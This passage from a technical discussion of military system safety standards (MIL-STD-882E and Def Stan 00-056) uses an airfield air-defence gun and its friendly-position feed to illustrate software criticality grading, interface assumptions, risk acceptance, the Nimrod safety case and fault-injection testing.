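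Defenders of prescribed rigor can reply that such data would be extremely hard to collect, because dangerous failures are rare and a programme that pays for more analysis probably also has better engineers and more time. The lack of a measured effect is therefore weak evidence that no effect exists. Defenders also point to civil aviation, where coding errors have rarely caused crashes. Developers there follow DO-178C, which also demands more work on software whose failure would be worse. That record is encouraging, but airliners also have redundant equipment, trained crews and strict regulators, so it is hard to know how much credit the standard deserves.

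A better defence is that testing alone cannot provide the confidence that a lethal system needs, as the three million clean passes show. Engineers also have to understand how the software works, and the LOR tasks require them to examine it. A buyer can write these tasks into a contract and inspect the work before anyone gets hurt. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense treats hazard analysis, which searches for the particular errors that could cause a mishap, as being as essential as the LOR tasks.

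This is a good case for analysing critical software, but a weaker one for the exact boundaries between levels. The rule that a function needs code analysis at SwCI 1 but not at SwCI 2 rests on judgement. Buyers would be wise to also ask for direct evidence, such as a demonstration that the gun will not fire when both identifications are missing. The complaint in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* that the standard is too general can also be right, since a list of tasks can be both vague and unproven.

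### Disputed categories and low grades

Suppliers have a reason to argue for a high category number, because the category can add or remove months of work. The wording is open to some interpretation. In category 4, avoiding a mishap does not require operator action. The feed's supplier could argue that the feed belongs in this category because the gun kills nobody if the operator does nothing. The feed would then be graded SwCI 3 and would need neither the design analysis nor the code analysis.

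An assessor can reasonably answer that category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the definitions restrict to Marginal and Negligible mishaps. Information that could lead to a death is safety-critical, so category 3 or a lower-numbered one fits better. But the matrix still has a cell for category 4 with a Catastrophic severity, which the supplier could cite in return. Category 2 isn't a perfect match either, because it describes an operator who must act to prevent a mishap, while the gun's operator causes one by acting on a false symbol. It is still the closest fit once the independent protection is gone, because it describes a fault that will "allow, or fail to prevent" the mishap.

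Engineers can also disagree about what counts toward the "several" protections in category 3. The transponder reply is only one, so the gun's engineers need at least one more. They may propose the operator, who could telephone the airfield before firing. If the crew has 12 seconds to decide and the call takes 30, the call doesn't count as a protection. An operator who sees only the console symbol isn't an independent check on it either, but one who can identify the aircraft through binoculars might be, in daylight and clear weather.

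These arguments normally go to the programme's system safety working group, where the buyer reviews the developer's definitions and grades. Reviewers from outside the programme may also examine them. *Developing a Software System for the Department of War* (Mutuel, 2026) offered a half-day session in August 2026 on what developers should expect from the Joint Services software review panel, with presenters from the Army, Navy and Air Force.

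An assessor can often spot a grade that is too low by comparing documents. The gun's hazard record lists a missing position as a cause of a Catastrophic mishap, so a feed that still has SwCI 4 is an obvious mismatch. Other warning signs include:

- a grade older than the connection it covers;
- a backup that the supplier cites to justify category 3, but that shares a cause with the function it backs up;
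- a relay or gateway with the label "Not Safety" on a link that carries safety-significant data;
- test records with only normal inputs;
- defect reports that the developer closed as minor because the function had a low grade.

Table VI does not show whether a feed has been graded too low. If the airfield authority grades its feed SwCI 1 and skips the code analysis, the programme must record a High contribution to risk. If it wrongly keeps the feed at SwCI 4 and finishes the safety tests, the programme has no missing work to report. A supplier that grades its feed correctly but has unfinished work can therefore have a higher recorded risk than one that never reconsidered its grade.

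## Recording what each side may assume about the other

Whoever regrades the airfield feed needs to know how the gun uses it, and to design safely, the gun's engineers need to know how the feed behaves. Under Def Stan 00-056, each contractor records what it assumes about neighbouring systems and what the owners of those systems may assume about its own. Contractors then compare these records and resolve any conflicts. Part 1 (Issue 8) of the standard contains the requirements, and Part 2 gives guidance on meeting them.

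### What a contractor delivers and what it analyses

The scope of supply is what the contractor delivers, including documents. The scope of analysis is the safety work it must do. The two can differ, and the contractor negotiates both with the buyer early in the project. In Part 1, the Ministry of Defence describes three extents of analysis. For the airfield gun, they might work like this:

| Extent | What the contractor analyses | What this means for the feed |
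|---|---|---|
| Reduced | Only parts or aspects of what it delivers | A contractor that analyses only the barrel and loading gear has no reason to look at the feed |
| Full | Everything it delivers, including interfaces to other systems | The contractor works out what a late position does to the gun, but not why the feed might send one |
| Enhanced | Systems beyond what it delivers | The contractor also examines the feed and finds that it delays positions when traffic is heavy |

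A reduced scope can be sensible where one system integrator can manage safety across several systems more efficiently, as the Ministry of Defence suggests in Part 2. But the integrator's contract may also leave out the feed, and then nobody examines it. Enhanced analysis suits integrators and older systems. It may cover a system that another company built, but it costs more and requires access to that system.

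The meaning of "full" is less clear. Part 1 explicitly includes interfaces, but Part 2 says full analysis covers the delivered system plus safety-relevant ancillary material, such as operating procedures. A contractor who relied on Part 2 might end the analysis at the socket where the feed's cable enters the gun. Part 1 contains the requirements, so its wording is the better guide, but a buyer can avoid the dispute by naming each external interface in the contract.

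### The duty to record and compare

Clause 7.1 deals with the organisations on each side of an interface, and clause 7.2 with the technical connection. Under clause 7.2, the contractor must:

- record all the assumptions and information that others need to integrate its system safely (7.2.1);
- record its own assumptions about any known system that will interface or interact with its own, whether that system exists or is only planned (7.2.2);
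- record what other organisations are entitled to assume about its system (7.2.3);
- define and manage the technical interfaces of each element that can operate in a system of systems (7.2.4).

For example, the gun's maker might record under 7.2.2 that friendly positions are no more than two seconds old, while the feed's contractor might record under 7.2.3 that they are no more than ten seconds old. Assumptions can also be physical. Besides data latency, the Ministry of Defence gives maximum electromagnetic field strength and connector materials as examples.

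Both kinds of record are necessary because a contractor can often make a promise only on a condition. For example, the gun's maker can promise that the computer will match friendly aircraft to their radar tracks if the positions are recent enough, but only the feed's contractor can say whether they will be.

Recording what others may assume also helps users nobody foresaw. The feed's developers could not have listed the gun among the systems that would use it, but if they had noted that positions may be ten seconds old, the gun's engineers would still have known about the delay years later.

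Clause 7.3 requires the contractor to assess the information it receives about interacting systems and take steps to resolve any inconsistencies (7.3.1). The contractor must also reconcile the assumptions at each boundary so that the systems operate safely together, recognising that a system still under development may have to change to suit the limits of another (7.3.2).

Part 2 includes a matrix showing which clauses a buyer can tailor. The Ministry of Defence marks 7.2.1 to 7.2.3 and 7.3.1 as mandatory, so changing them needs a robust justification. It marks 7.2.4 and 7.3.2 as tailorable. A contract could therefore require the gun's maker to act on a mismatch with the feed while dropping the duty to make the two work safely together. For an interface that can contribute to a death, the buyer should keep 7.3.2.

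### The information set safety summary

The contractor records these assumptions in the information set, which is all the safety-related design and analysis data it keeps. This set is usually far too large to give to the team on the other side of the interface, so the information set safety summary condenses what an integrator or operator needs, especially where the contractor cannot itself assess the risk to life.

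Part 2 illustrates this with an off-the-shelf winch. Its maker knows that it can trap hands, that it may lock or stick, and how much it can lift. The maker doesn't know whether a ship will use the winch to move stores or lower a lifeboat, so it cannot judge the overall risk. It puts what it knows in a safety summary. The safety case for the lifeboat system then draws on that summary, and the system's engineers may decide to fit a guard.

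The Ministry of Defence lists six topics for the summary. For the feed, the entries might include:

| Topic | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Feed software 5.0, from receiving aircraft data to sending position messages |
| Accidents, hazards and failure modes | Missing, late and wrong positions, including faults that matter little for traffic advice |
| Assumptions, dependencies and limitations | Positions may be ten seconds old; some depend on working transponders; hospital helicopters are not covered |
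| Context of use | Traffic advice; a priority channel, which nobody uses, is designed to deliver positions within two seconds |
| Unusual aspects of the design | A user could mistake a missing entry for proof that no friendly aircraft is there |
| Safety justification | Measured delays in heavy traffic, and the risks that users must control themselves |

Under the Part 2 guidance, the summary should include low-risk hazards and accessible capabilities that current users don't need, such as the priority channel. A safety case report about traffic advice could reasonably omit both. The contractor must also pass on information that others need for safety, but Part 1 limits this duty to the ministry, regulators and organisations named in the contract. The feed's contract should therefore name the gun's maker.

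### Reconciling two seconds with ten

Suppose the two-second limit in the interface control document is still a draft. The gun's maker proposed it, and the airfield authority has not signed. The gun's maker then reads the feed's safety summary and finds a guarantee of ten seconds. For an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second, the distance from its reported position could be:

- 250 × 2 = 500 metres under the gun maker's assumption;
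- 250 × 10 = 2,500 metres under the feed owner's guarantee.

If the computer accepts a match within 600 metres, allowing 500 for movement and 100 for measurement error, a position that is ten seconds old will not match. Only the transponder reply would then prevent a hostile symbol.

The feed's owner guarantees only that positions will arrive within ten seconds, even in bad conditions. A trial held on a quiet day could easily miss the problem, because every position might arrive within a second and the gun maker's assumption would look correct.

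There are several ways to resolve the mismatch:

| Resolution | Main drawback | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| The airfield provides the priority channel | Nobody has tested it in heavy traffic, and it may slow the service to other users | Airfield authority, the feed's contractor and the Ministry of Defence |
| The computer accepts matches within 2,600 metres | A hostile aircraft near an old friendly position may get a friendly symbol | The gun's maker and the Ministry of Defence |
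| The computer predicts where each aircraft is now from its earlier positions | The aircraft may have turned | The gun's maker and the Ministry of Defence, with the airfield authority guaranteeing accurate time stamps |
| The computer ignores positions more than two seconds old and shows "unknown" if the transponder reply is also missing | The operator sees more unknown aircraft and may be slower to fire at an attacker | The gun's maker and the Ministry of Defence |
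| The gun holds fire whenever friendly aircraft are nearby | The airfield loses the gun's protection at those times | The gun's operational commander, the airfield authority and the Ministry of Defence |
| Both systems stay as they are | The risk remains | The accountable person, who must judge it tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable |

The Ministry of Defence requires that it agree to any changes that resolve an incompatibility, because they may go beyond one contractor's responsibility. The other names in the table are inferred from who owns or operates each part.

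Widening the match from 600 to 2,600 metres multiplies the area around each reported position by (2,600 ÷ 600)², or about 19. Prediction works well in straight flight, but if an aircraft starts turning at three degrees per second just after its last report, a straight-line prediction will be about 650 metres off ten seconds later, which exceeds the 600-metre limit.

Clause 7.3.2 points towards changing the gun, since it is still under development and the feed is already in service. The best answer is probably to use the priority channel and have the computer ignore positions more than two seconds old. If the channel slows down, the aircraft becomes "unknown" rather than hostile. The feed's contractor would need to test the channel before guaranteeing the two-second limit, and both sides would update their records.

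### What the records can miss

In a note to clause 7.2, the Ministry of Defence acknowledges that "such a scheme will not be infallible", because contractors can anticipate only some of the ways people will use their systems. The scheme is meant to limit the risk of unsafe behaviour emerging when systems are combined, without overburdening contractors.

The hardest assumptions to record are the ones people make without noticing. The two-second limit is easy to write down because a designer had to choose a number. But the gun's engineers might never write "friendly aircraft stay in the feed until they have landed" because it seems too obvious. They would then be unprepared for an abandoned landing. Asking what the design relies on in each phase of flight would uncover some of these assumptions, but probably not all.

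The comparison also needs a safety summary for the feed, which may not exist if the feed's contract predates these requirements. The airfield authority may also be part of the ministry, on which Def Stan 00-056 cannot place requirements. Part 2 offers a partial remedy by suggesting that bidders say what safety information they need about government-furnished items. A bidder for the gun contract could then ask how old the feed's positions may be.

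Uncertain data makes the records harder to write. The Ministry of Defence notes that a neighbouring system might use artificial intelligence and pass probabilistic data across the interface. Suppose the feed adds a camera system that identifies aircraft without transponders and reports one as "92% likely to be friendly". If that figure is accurate, about eight in every hundred aircraft reported this way are not friendly. The figure may be much less accurate in fog or for unfamiliar aircraft types. The gun's maker needs to know what the percentage means, when it is reliable and what the computer should do below a given value.

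The ministry's note therefore puts more emphasis on the command summary, a short document for commanders on a system's limits and main safety risks. This would help a commander decide whether to use the camera data in fog, but it would help much less when a crew has 12 seconds to decide about a single aircraft. The limits should also go in the information set safety summary, where the gun's designers can use them to set a threshold.

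### What Def Stan 00-055 adds for software

A companion standard, Def Stan 00-055, covers programmable elements, meaning software and programmable hardware. In Part 2 of 00-056, the Ministry of Defence sets out the six principles behind it:

1. Define safety requirements that address the element's contribution to system hazards.
2. Maintain their intent when breaking them down into smaller requirements.
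3. Satisfy them.
4. Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour, including in how the element generates and uses data.
5. Establish confidence in proportion to the element's contribution to risk.
6. Address the safety consequences of adaptive behaviour.

The second principle matters for the feed's guarantee. Suppose its developers divide the ten seconds among three programs, allowing each three seconds. Every program could meet its limit while queues between them added four seconds, making the position 13 seconds old. The fifth principle has a similar purpose to the US level of rigor. The sixth would apply if the feed learned from experience to send positions from busy areas first. Positions from elsewhere could then become older than the guarantee allows, even if nobody had released new software.

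Contractors apply 00-055 through civil or other open standards. They then address any "Military Delta", the gap between the evidence those standards produce and what the military needs. The ministry lists cyber security, data safety and artificial intelligence as possible gaps.

Engineers normally trace each safety requirement to the part of the software that implements it. The Ministry of Defence accepts that this may be impossible with machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples. The contractor must then preserve the intent of the requirement, document its approach in the safety management plan and provide alternative arguments that keep the hazard log valid. For the camera system, no identifiable piece of code may correspond to "recognise visiting aircraft", so the contractor might offer test results for each visiting type instead. Part 1 does not specify how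 many images or what error rate would be enough, so the two sides could disagree about whether the results are sufficient.

### What changed from Issue 4

In Issue 4, from 2007, one of the Ministry of Defence's key objectives was to identify and effectively manage interfaces between systems, organisations, safety cases and safety management systems. The contractor also had to pass on safety information that other parties needed, as agreed with or directed by the duty holder, the role closest to today's accountable person. Issue 8 turns that broad objective into more specific duties, and requires the assumptions each side makes about the other to be recorded in a named document.

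Issue 4 was stricter about hazards outside the contractor's control. The contractor had to record such a hazard in its log and notify the duty holder. The entry could close only when the duty holder or the hazard's owner confirmed that the risk was low enough. Under that rule, the problem of old positions would have stayed open in the gun's hazard log until one of them confirmed this. Issue 8's hazard-tracking clause has no such requirement. Part 2 allows buyers to add requirements, so a buyer could restore the rule in the gun's contract.

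### Goals compared with tasks

Def Stan 00-056 is largely goal-based. It sets out what a contractor must achieve and demonstrate but leaves the method open, whereas MIL-STD-882E offers a list of tasks.

The British approach has a clear advantage at external interfaces. A supplier working to the mandatory clauses must record its assumptions about known neighbours even if the buyer does not think to order a separate analysis, whereas an American buyer has to order Task 209 to get more than the general duty. Goals also adapt more easily to unusual products and to new methods such as STPA.

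A buyer can more easily check whether a contractor has completed tasks than whether it has met goals. The American tasks also list faults to look for, while clause 7.2 does not. A contractor working to goals could record many assumptions without considering what happens when a position arrives late, so reviewing the work takes more skill. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the loss of a British patrol aircraft and its 14 crew over Afghanistan in 2006. It found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. A task list might not have changed that attitude, since a contractor can also complete tasks carelessly.

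In Part 2 of 00-056, the Ministry of Defence accepts MIL-STD-882E, which it calls process-based, as a way of meeting much of 00-056, provided the contractor fills gaps such as the safety case, which MIL-STD-882E does not require. Where a safety summary alone is enough, the ministry tells contractors to base it on Section 4 and Task 205 of MIL-STD-882E. Task 209 would be a better starting point for the part about neighbouring systems with different owners, because the engineers of those systems are among the people who most need the summary.

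For the airfield gun, a British buyer could add the American fault list to clause 7.2, so that the contractor has to consider late and missing positions. An American buyer could add a requirement to Task 209 that both sides record how old a position may be.

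## Dividing responsibility among prime contractors, subcontractors and duty holders

When the gun's maker and the airfield find that one expects positions within two seconds and the other promises them within ten, someone must pay for a repair and someone must take responsibility for any remaining risk. In both the US and the UK, companies do most of the work of finding and fixing hazards, and a government official accepts the remaining risk. This division is fairly simple within one contract but harder at an external interface, where each side may have its own company, budget and official.

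Suppose the gun's maker is the prime contractor, meaning it holds the main contract for the gun, and buys the radar from a subcontractor. Another company maintains the airfield feed under its own contract with the government and has no contract with the gun's maker. American documents call such a company an associate contractor.

### Passing requirements down and across

Flow-down means repeating a requirement from the main contract in the contracts beneath it. Even when a contract specifies no tasks, the Department of Defense requires the programme manager and the contractor to ensure that applicable requirements flow down to subcontractors, vendors and suppliers. Task 101 also requires the contractor to define the hazard analyses, risk inputs and verification data that each supplier must produce, including the format and method, and to bring suppliers' hazard data into the hazard tracking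 system.

The format in which each company reports its figures affects the result. If the radar company reports one lost reply per 10,000 operating hours and the gun's maker calculates risk per aircraft pass, nobody can combine the two figures without knowing how many aircraft pass per operating hour.

Subcontractors can also receive a requirement without the reason for it. "Report each coded reply within 0.2 seconds" gives a radar engineer a target but does not explain that a missing reply can put a hostile symbol on a friendly aircraft. An engineer who knows this is more likely to mention an oddity, such as replies that overlap when two aircraft fly close together. The prime contractor should therefore explain the hazard when it passes down the requirement.

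Task 101 also lists associate contractors among those to whom requirements are passed down, but the gun's maker has no contract with the company that supplies the feed, so it can't impose those requirements by contract. A buyer who orders Task 101 for the gun should therefore put matching duties in the feed's contract.

The system safety program plan, Task 102, covers the relationship between associates. The contractor must define each associate's role and the "safety interfaces" between the companies, which here means organisational arrangements such as who sends which hazard analysis to whom. The plan must also set up teams or working groups with a representative from each company, schedule technical meetings, and give procedures for handling safety issues that arise between associates. It also covers mitigations, including how the contractor will judge their cost and effectiveness and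 allocate the work of implementing them.

These duties apply only "to the extent covered in the contract", and one company's plan does not by itself bind another. The gun's maker could assign the second radar source to the feed's company, but that company's manager could decline.

Task 103 of MIL-STD-882C, the 1993 edition of the Department of Defense's system safety standard, was devoted to integrating and managing associate contractors, subcontractors, and architect and engineering firms. One contractor acted as integrator, examining the interfaces between the associates' products and trying to settle their safety disagreements. It referred disputes it could not settle to the "managing activity", usually the government buyer.

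Task 103 in edition E is a hazard management plan, so a buyer who copies the number from an old statement of work will get a different document. A buyer who wants an integrator can still write the older duties into the contract as an addition to Task 102.

### Who may accept a risk in the United States

Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems, the level of a risk determines who may accept it.

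| Risk level | Who accepts it | Formal concurrence by user representative |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, or the defense acquisition executive | Required |
| Serious | An official at program executive officer level | Required |
| Medium | Program manager | Not required |
| Low | Program manager | Not required |

A component acquisition executive is the senior purchasing official of a military department, such as the Army. A program executive officer oversees a group of related programmes. The user representative must hold a rank equivalent to that of the official who accepts the risk, which makes it harder for that official to overrule the representative's objections.

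This division dates back to at least November 2013, when it appeared in an interim instruction quoted in NDIA slides, but the job titles are changing. The Air Force redesignated its program executive officers as portfolio acquisition executives from 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*, a notice on a website about Air Force acquisition. GovWin IQ's *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes* describes an order to reorganise these offices across the department. The new executives presumably inherit the authority to accept Serious risks. The department also changed its main acquisition instruction on 8 April 2026, according to AFACPO's *New DoWI 5000.02 incorporated into Modernization Process Model v26.04.17* (2026), so a programme should check the current wording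 before naming a job title in its plan.

### When a hazard spans two programmes

A Department of Defense instruction gives the lead military department the authority to accept risk for a joint programme. The instruction's system safety rules do not cover hazards that the systems of two separate programmes create together, and this gap can change who signs to accept the risk.

The gun's hazard started at about 0.0047 shootdowns per gun lifetime, a High risk that only an acquisition executive can accept. About 0.0040 of this comes from the shared cause, such as a dead transponder or an abandoned landing. If the gun's programme treated the shared cause as the airfield's responsibility and recorded only the other 0.0007, the risk would be rated Serious, and an official one level lower could accept it. The airfield's programme might record nothing, because the feed by itself harms nobody. No official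 would then have accepted the whole risk, even though both records could look complete.

A sensible remedy is to rate the hazard once, including causes from both sides, and send it to someone with authority over both programmes. If the Army owns both the gun and the feed, its acquisition executive has that authority. If the Air Force owns the feed, the two services' executives could both sign, or the decision could go to the defense acquisition executive.

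The pilots may also be unrepresented. For a trial, the user representative comes from the command responsible for the people exposed to the risk, which would include the pilots' command if friendly aircraft were flying nearby. When the gun enters service, the representative is the command that the Pentagon's requirements process has designated to represent the users. That is probably the gun crews' command, although the pilots could be shot down. A programme manager can fix this by asking the pilots' command to concur as well.

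### How the UK separates evidence from judgement

In the UK, a named person in the Ministry of Defence makes the final judgement on risk, and contractors supply the evidence for it.

That person's title varies. The Ministry of Defence uses "accountable person" in the 2023 issue of Def Stan 00-056 and distinguishes two of them. One is responsible for safety in buying the gun, and the other for safety in operating it, in particular places and under particular commanders. The ministry's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts* (2022), a procedure for its purchasing teams, still uses "Duty Holder". So does the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military flying within the Defence Safety Authority. Its rules set three levels of aviation duty holder (senior, operating and delivery), with the head of a service at the top.

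The meaning of "safety case" also varies. In military aviation, the ministry uses the term only for the safety case covering the whole air system, and calls a contractor's contribution a safety assessment. A gun engineer and an airfield engineer could therefore mean different documents by "safety case".

Where the Ministry of Defence, the contractor and the subcontractors each run their own safety management system, Clause 4.1.10 requires the contractor's safety management plan to document how those systems connect, how the parties will resolve differences in method and terminology, and where each party's responsibility and accountability end. Clause 5.3, the British flow-down rule, requires the contractor to ensure that the relevant requirements are met throughout the supply chain, and to arrange deliverables and audits that can show it. The ministry also holds the contractor responsible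 for its subcontractors' work.

Clause 7.1 covers organisations under other contracts as well as the contractor's own subcontractors. The contractor must identify every party relevant to safety, including those responsible for interfacing systems, and record in the plan how it will work with them. It must then cooperate with the organisations identified in the plan and communicate with them promptly. If the gun's maker forgets to list the airfield authority, it breaches the duty to identify but has no duty under the clause to cooperate with the authority. A reviewer should therefore compare the plan's list of organisations with the owners of the systems in the N-squared diagram.

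#### Safety committees

Most of this coordination happens in a safety committee, which combines the contractor's engineering knowledge with the ministry's knowledge of operations, neighbouring systems and acceptable risk. The contractor must take part, let the committee see its safety data, and help set up a committee if none exists. When a contract includes support in service, the committee must approve any changes to the system beforehand.

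If the gun and the feed each have a committee, the Ministry of Defence expects the two committees to collaborate and adjust the scope of analysis so that they neither miss nor duplicate work. It suggests inviting subcontractors to the top-level committee or forming a special working group, which saves the ministry's people from sitting on every supplier's committee.

A committee can recommend or endorse a safety decision, but its agreement does not replace the accountable person's judgement. People can easily forget this after a long meeting in which everyone agreed.

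#### Why a contractor cannot make the final judgement

The "unknown" symbol protects friendly pilots, but suppose it adds four seconds to the response when a real attacker arrives. The Ministry of Defence recognises that for a defensive system, failing to act can itself be a hazard. It wants a reasonable balance between the two dangers, agreed with the safety panel and other interested parties. The gun's maker can estimate both effects, but someone with military responsibilities must decide how much extra exposure to attack is acceptable to protect friendly pilots.

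The contractor still has its own legal duties, even after an accountable person has signed off the design. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, anyone who designs or supplies an article for use at work must make it safe so far as is reasonably practicable, allowing for foreseeable operator error or inattention. Contractors also cannot claim the Crown's immunity from prosecution.

### Equipment that the contractor cannot inspect

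Suppose the army supplies the unit that generates the radar's coded question and checks the aircraft's coded reply. The unit is sealed because its codes are secret, and the gun's maker is not allowed to see its circuits or software. The maker must still build a safe gun with the unit inside.

The Department of Defense requires the Task 102 plan to cover the integration of government-provided hardware and software, but the plan cannot supply data that the contractor lacks. The Ministry of Defence accepts that bidders may be unable to assess government-furnished items before they tender, so substantial work may remain after the contract is signed. It also tells contractors to report early any unavoidable restriction, such as foreign export controls, that would prevent an independent safety auditor from seeing the data. Confidentiality agreements are a common solution.

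Even without access, the gun's maker can assume that the unit might give no reply, a late reply or a false "friendly" reply, and trace how each would affect the console. It can also test the unit from outside. A thousand trials without a failure would support a claim that the failure probability is at most about 0.3%, but only under the conditions of the trials.

The government has to do the part of the analysis that requires access to the design. It can give the gun's maker a summary of the unit's known failures and limits without revealing the codes, or have security-cleared engineers analyse the unit and report its effects on the gun. If it does neither, the maker should keep the hazard open, state which evidence is missing, and avoid a design in which this unit alone decides whether an aircraft looks friendly. The accountable person then knows that part of the risk estimate rests only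 on testing the unit from the outside. Calling the unit "proven in service" would hide that limitation, since its earlier service may have been on a ship with a different radar.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known British example of divided safety work going wrong is the safety case for Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft lost over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after it caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air. *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss, concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. This was an interface hazard inside one aircraft, between a duct from the early design and refuelling equipment that engineers added years later.

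Three organisations shared the work on the aircraft's safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, identifying and assessing hazards. The ministry's Nimrod project team completed the third phase and was responsible for the whole safety case. QinetiQ, a defence research company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that, at handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team signed off the reports without reading them carefully. It then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed the duct hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading any of the reports.

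Each organisation could take some reassurance from the others. The project team had the manufacturer's work and an independent adviser's support, QinetiQ had a customer who seemed satisfied, and BAE Systems had a customer responsible for checking what it delivered. BAE Systems' position has some merit, since a careful reader of the reports could have found the open hazards. But a customer's failure to read the reports carefully is a poor excuse for a supplier who knows what the customer has missed.

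The UK government created the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010 as a regulator separate from the teams that buy and operate aircraft. The authority became part of the new Defence Safety Authority in 2015. The 2010 reforms also introduced named aviation duty holders, who make it harder for a risk to life to belong to a project team without any one person being responsible for it.

The current version of 00-056 also separates two kinds of auditor. The contractor's own safety auditor checks whether the contractor is following its plan. An independent safety auditor, appointed by the Ministry of Defence, can assess whether the plan is adequate. Neither helps much if the auditor doesn't read the analysis. XV230 would have benefited more from a rule that nobody signs off while a potentially Catastrophic hazard is unclassified or has no named person working on it.

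### Who should integrate the work

A buyer with several contractors can make one of them the integrating prime. This works well for interfaces inside the gun, because the gun's maker writes the radar company's contract and can withhold payment until a hazard analysis arrives. The government also has one company to hold responsible. The arrangement is weaker at the airfield, where the maker has no such power. The company that supplies the feed may hesitate to give design data to a firm that could compete for its next contract. And a prime has a financial reason to prefer repairs on the other side of the interface.

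Associate contractors can instead work as equals in a working group. The engineers who know each system then talk directly, and no company has to hand its designs to a rival's management. The arrangement takes little effort to run with two cooperative companies but gets harder with each one that joins. It also depends on the companies agreeing. If the feed's company thinks the gun should tolerate ten-second delays and the gun's maker thinks the feed should be faster, the dispute can go unresolved for months. The group therefore needs a chair with the authority to settle disputes and the money to pay for the resulting changes.

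The government can take that role by acting as integrator. It can amend both contracts, inspect the sealed identification unit and bring in the pilots. The US Missile Defense Agency did a similar task in its own safety assessment. But the government needs enough engineers to do the job well. On Nimrod, the project team rated the remaining hazards without having properly read the analysis behind them. If the same office both analyses and accepts the risk, a mistake may go unnoticed outside that office.

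For the airfield gun, a mixture works best. The gun's maker should integrate everything it buys, and a government office should integrate the gun with the feed, because only the government has authority over both. That office should chair a working group of the contractors, and the official who accepts the risk should come from outside the office. The table applies this arrangement to the hazard "friendly aircraft classed as hostile". The acceptance row follows the official rules, and the other rows are suggestions.

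| Work | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Find causes inside the gun | Gun's maker, using the radar subcontractor's hazard data | The same |
| Find causes inside the feed | Feed's contractor, if its contract orders the analysis | Feed's contractor, within its scope of analysis |
| Find causes shared by the feed and the transponder | Government integration office, with both contractors | Ministry integration team, through the two safety committees |
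| Analyse the sealed identification unit | Government office that holds the design | The same |
| Rate the combined risk | Government integration office | Ministry integration team, from the contractors' evidence |
| Add the "unknown" symbol and firing block | Gun's maker | The same |
| Add airfield radar as a second source | Feed's contractor, on the airfield authority's order | The same |
| Change landing and transponder procedures | Airfield authority and flying squadrons | The same |
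| Speak for those exposed | User representative, plus the pilots' command | Gun operators and flying squadrons, through the safety committee |
| Accept the remaining risk | Component or defense acquisition executive while it is High; program executive officer level once it is Serious | Accountable person, who must judge it tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable |

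## Verifying interface controls and keeping the analysis current

The two main repairs in the hazard record for the airfield gun are a second source of friendly positions and an "unknown" symbol that blocks firing. Nobody should rely on either until someone has shown that it works. The Department of Defense requires programmes to verify that each chosen mitigation is in place and to validate that it is effective, even if the contract names no tasks. An engineer who finds the firing block in gun software 2.2 has verified that it is in place, but still has to validate it by showing that it stops the gun from firing at a friendly aircraft.

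Task 401, safety verification, requires the contractor to plan and carry out checks on safety-significant hardware, software and procedures, and report the results. If the contractor cannot determine by analysis or inspection whether a mitigation is adequate, it must test the mitigation. Where a safety test is not feasible, the contractor recommends a substitute, such as a laboratory test, a mock-up or a simulation. The contractor must also consider "induced or simulated failures" but could decide against them, so the buyer should list the failures it wants to see.

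The Ministry of Defence also prefers tests in most cases. It requires engineering work that can detect counter-evidence, meaning evidence that the system might not meet its safety requirements. A test that sends only normal messages under favourable conditions is unlikely to find any.

### Inspecting the link and breaking it on purpose

The easiest check is to compare each side's design, code and recorded messages with the interface control document, entry by entry. An inspector might find that the feed sends identity codes of up to eight characters and the gun stores only six. But this check can miss errors in the document itself. An inspector could pass both sides of the link even though the document doesn't give a reference level for the altitude field.

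Fault injection tests behaviour. Engineers put a device or program in the link that deletes, delays, alters or repeats messages on command, then watch what the receiver does. For the gun, they could switch off a test aircraft's transponder, so that the result depends on the feed alone, and unload the gun. A short plan might include:

| Injected fault | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Positions arrive 1.9 seconds old | Friendly symbol |
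| Positions arrive 2.1 seconds old | "Unknown", with firing blocked |
| The feed omits the test aircraft | "Unknown", with firing blocked |
| The gun computer's clock runs six seconds fast | "Unknown", with firing blocked, and a clock alarm |
| The computer restarts before any position arrives | No hostile symbol until the first valid message |
| The whole feed goes silent | Alarm, and "unknown" for the test aircraft |

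The third row applies whether the aircraft is missing because of a broken feed, a dead transponder, a controller's mistake or an abandoned landing. The gun's computer receives the same thing in each case, so engineers can test the response without first listing every cause.

Injecting faults does not show engineers how often each fault will happen. The gun's risk estimate depends on how often both identifications disappear together, and deleting a message on purpose does not measure that rate. The test also covers only the faults that someone thought to inject. Testing each side's software to its level of rigor may reveal others.

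### Simulators and real neighbours

The gun's maker will probably do most of its testing against a simulator, a program that sends position messages like those from the feed. The simulator is available every day and can simulate 40 aircraft at once or a different storm every hour.

A simulator also reflects the assumptions of whoever wrote it. If the gun's engineers build their two-second limit into the simulator, the gun can pass 10,000 simulated flights and still fail with a real feed that takes ten seconds. More runs would not help, because the simulator and the gun contain the same mistake. The feed's contractor should therefore write the simulator or at least check it, and the engineers should compare its output with recordings of the real feed, including recordings from days when the feed performed badly.

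In US testing, checking a simulation has three parts. Verification shows that the simulation matches its specification, validation shows that it matches the real thing closely enough, and accreditation is the official decision to accept it for a particular use. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, reported in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the US missile defence system still had no accredited model of Patriot, one of its main weapons. DOT&E also disapproved one test plan and one test master plan that fiscal year because they lacked the resources for verification, validation and accreditation.

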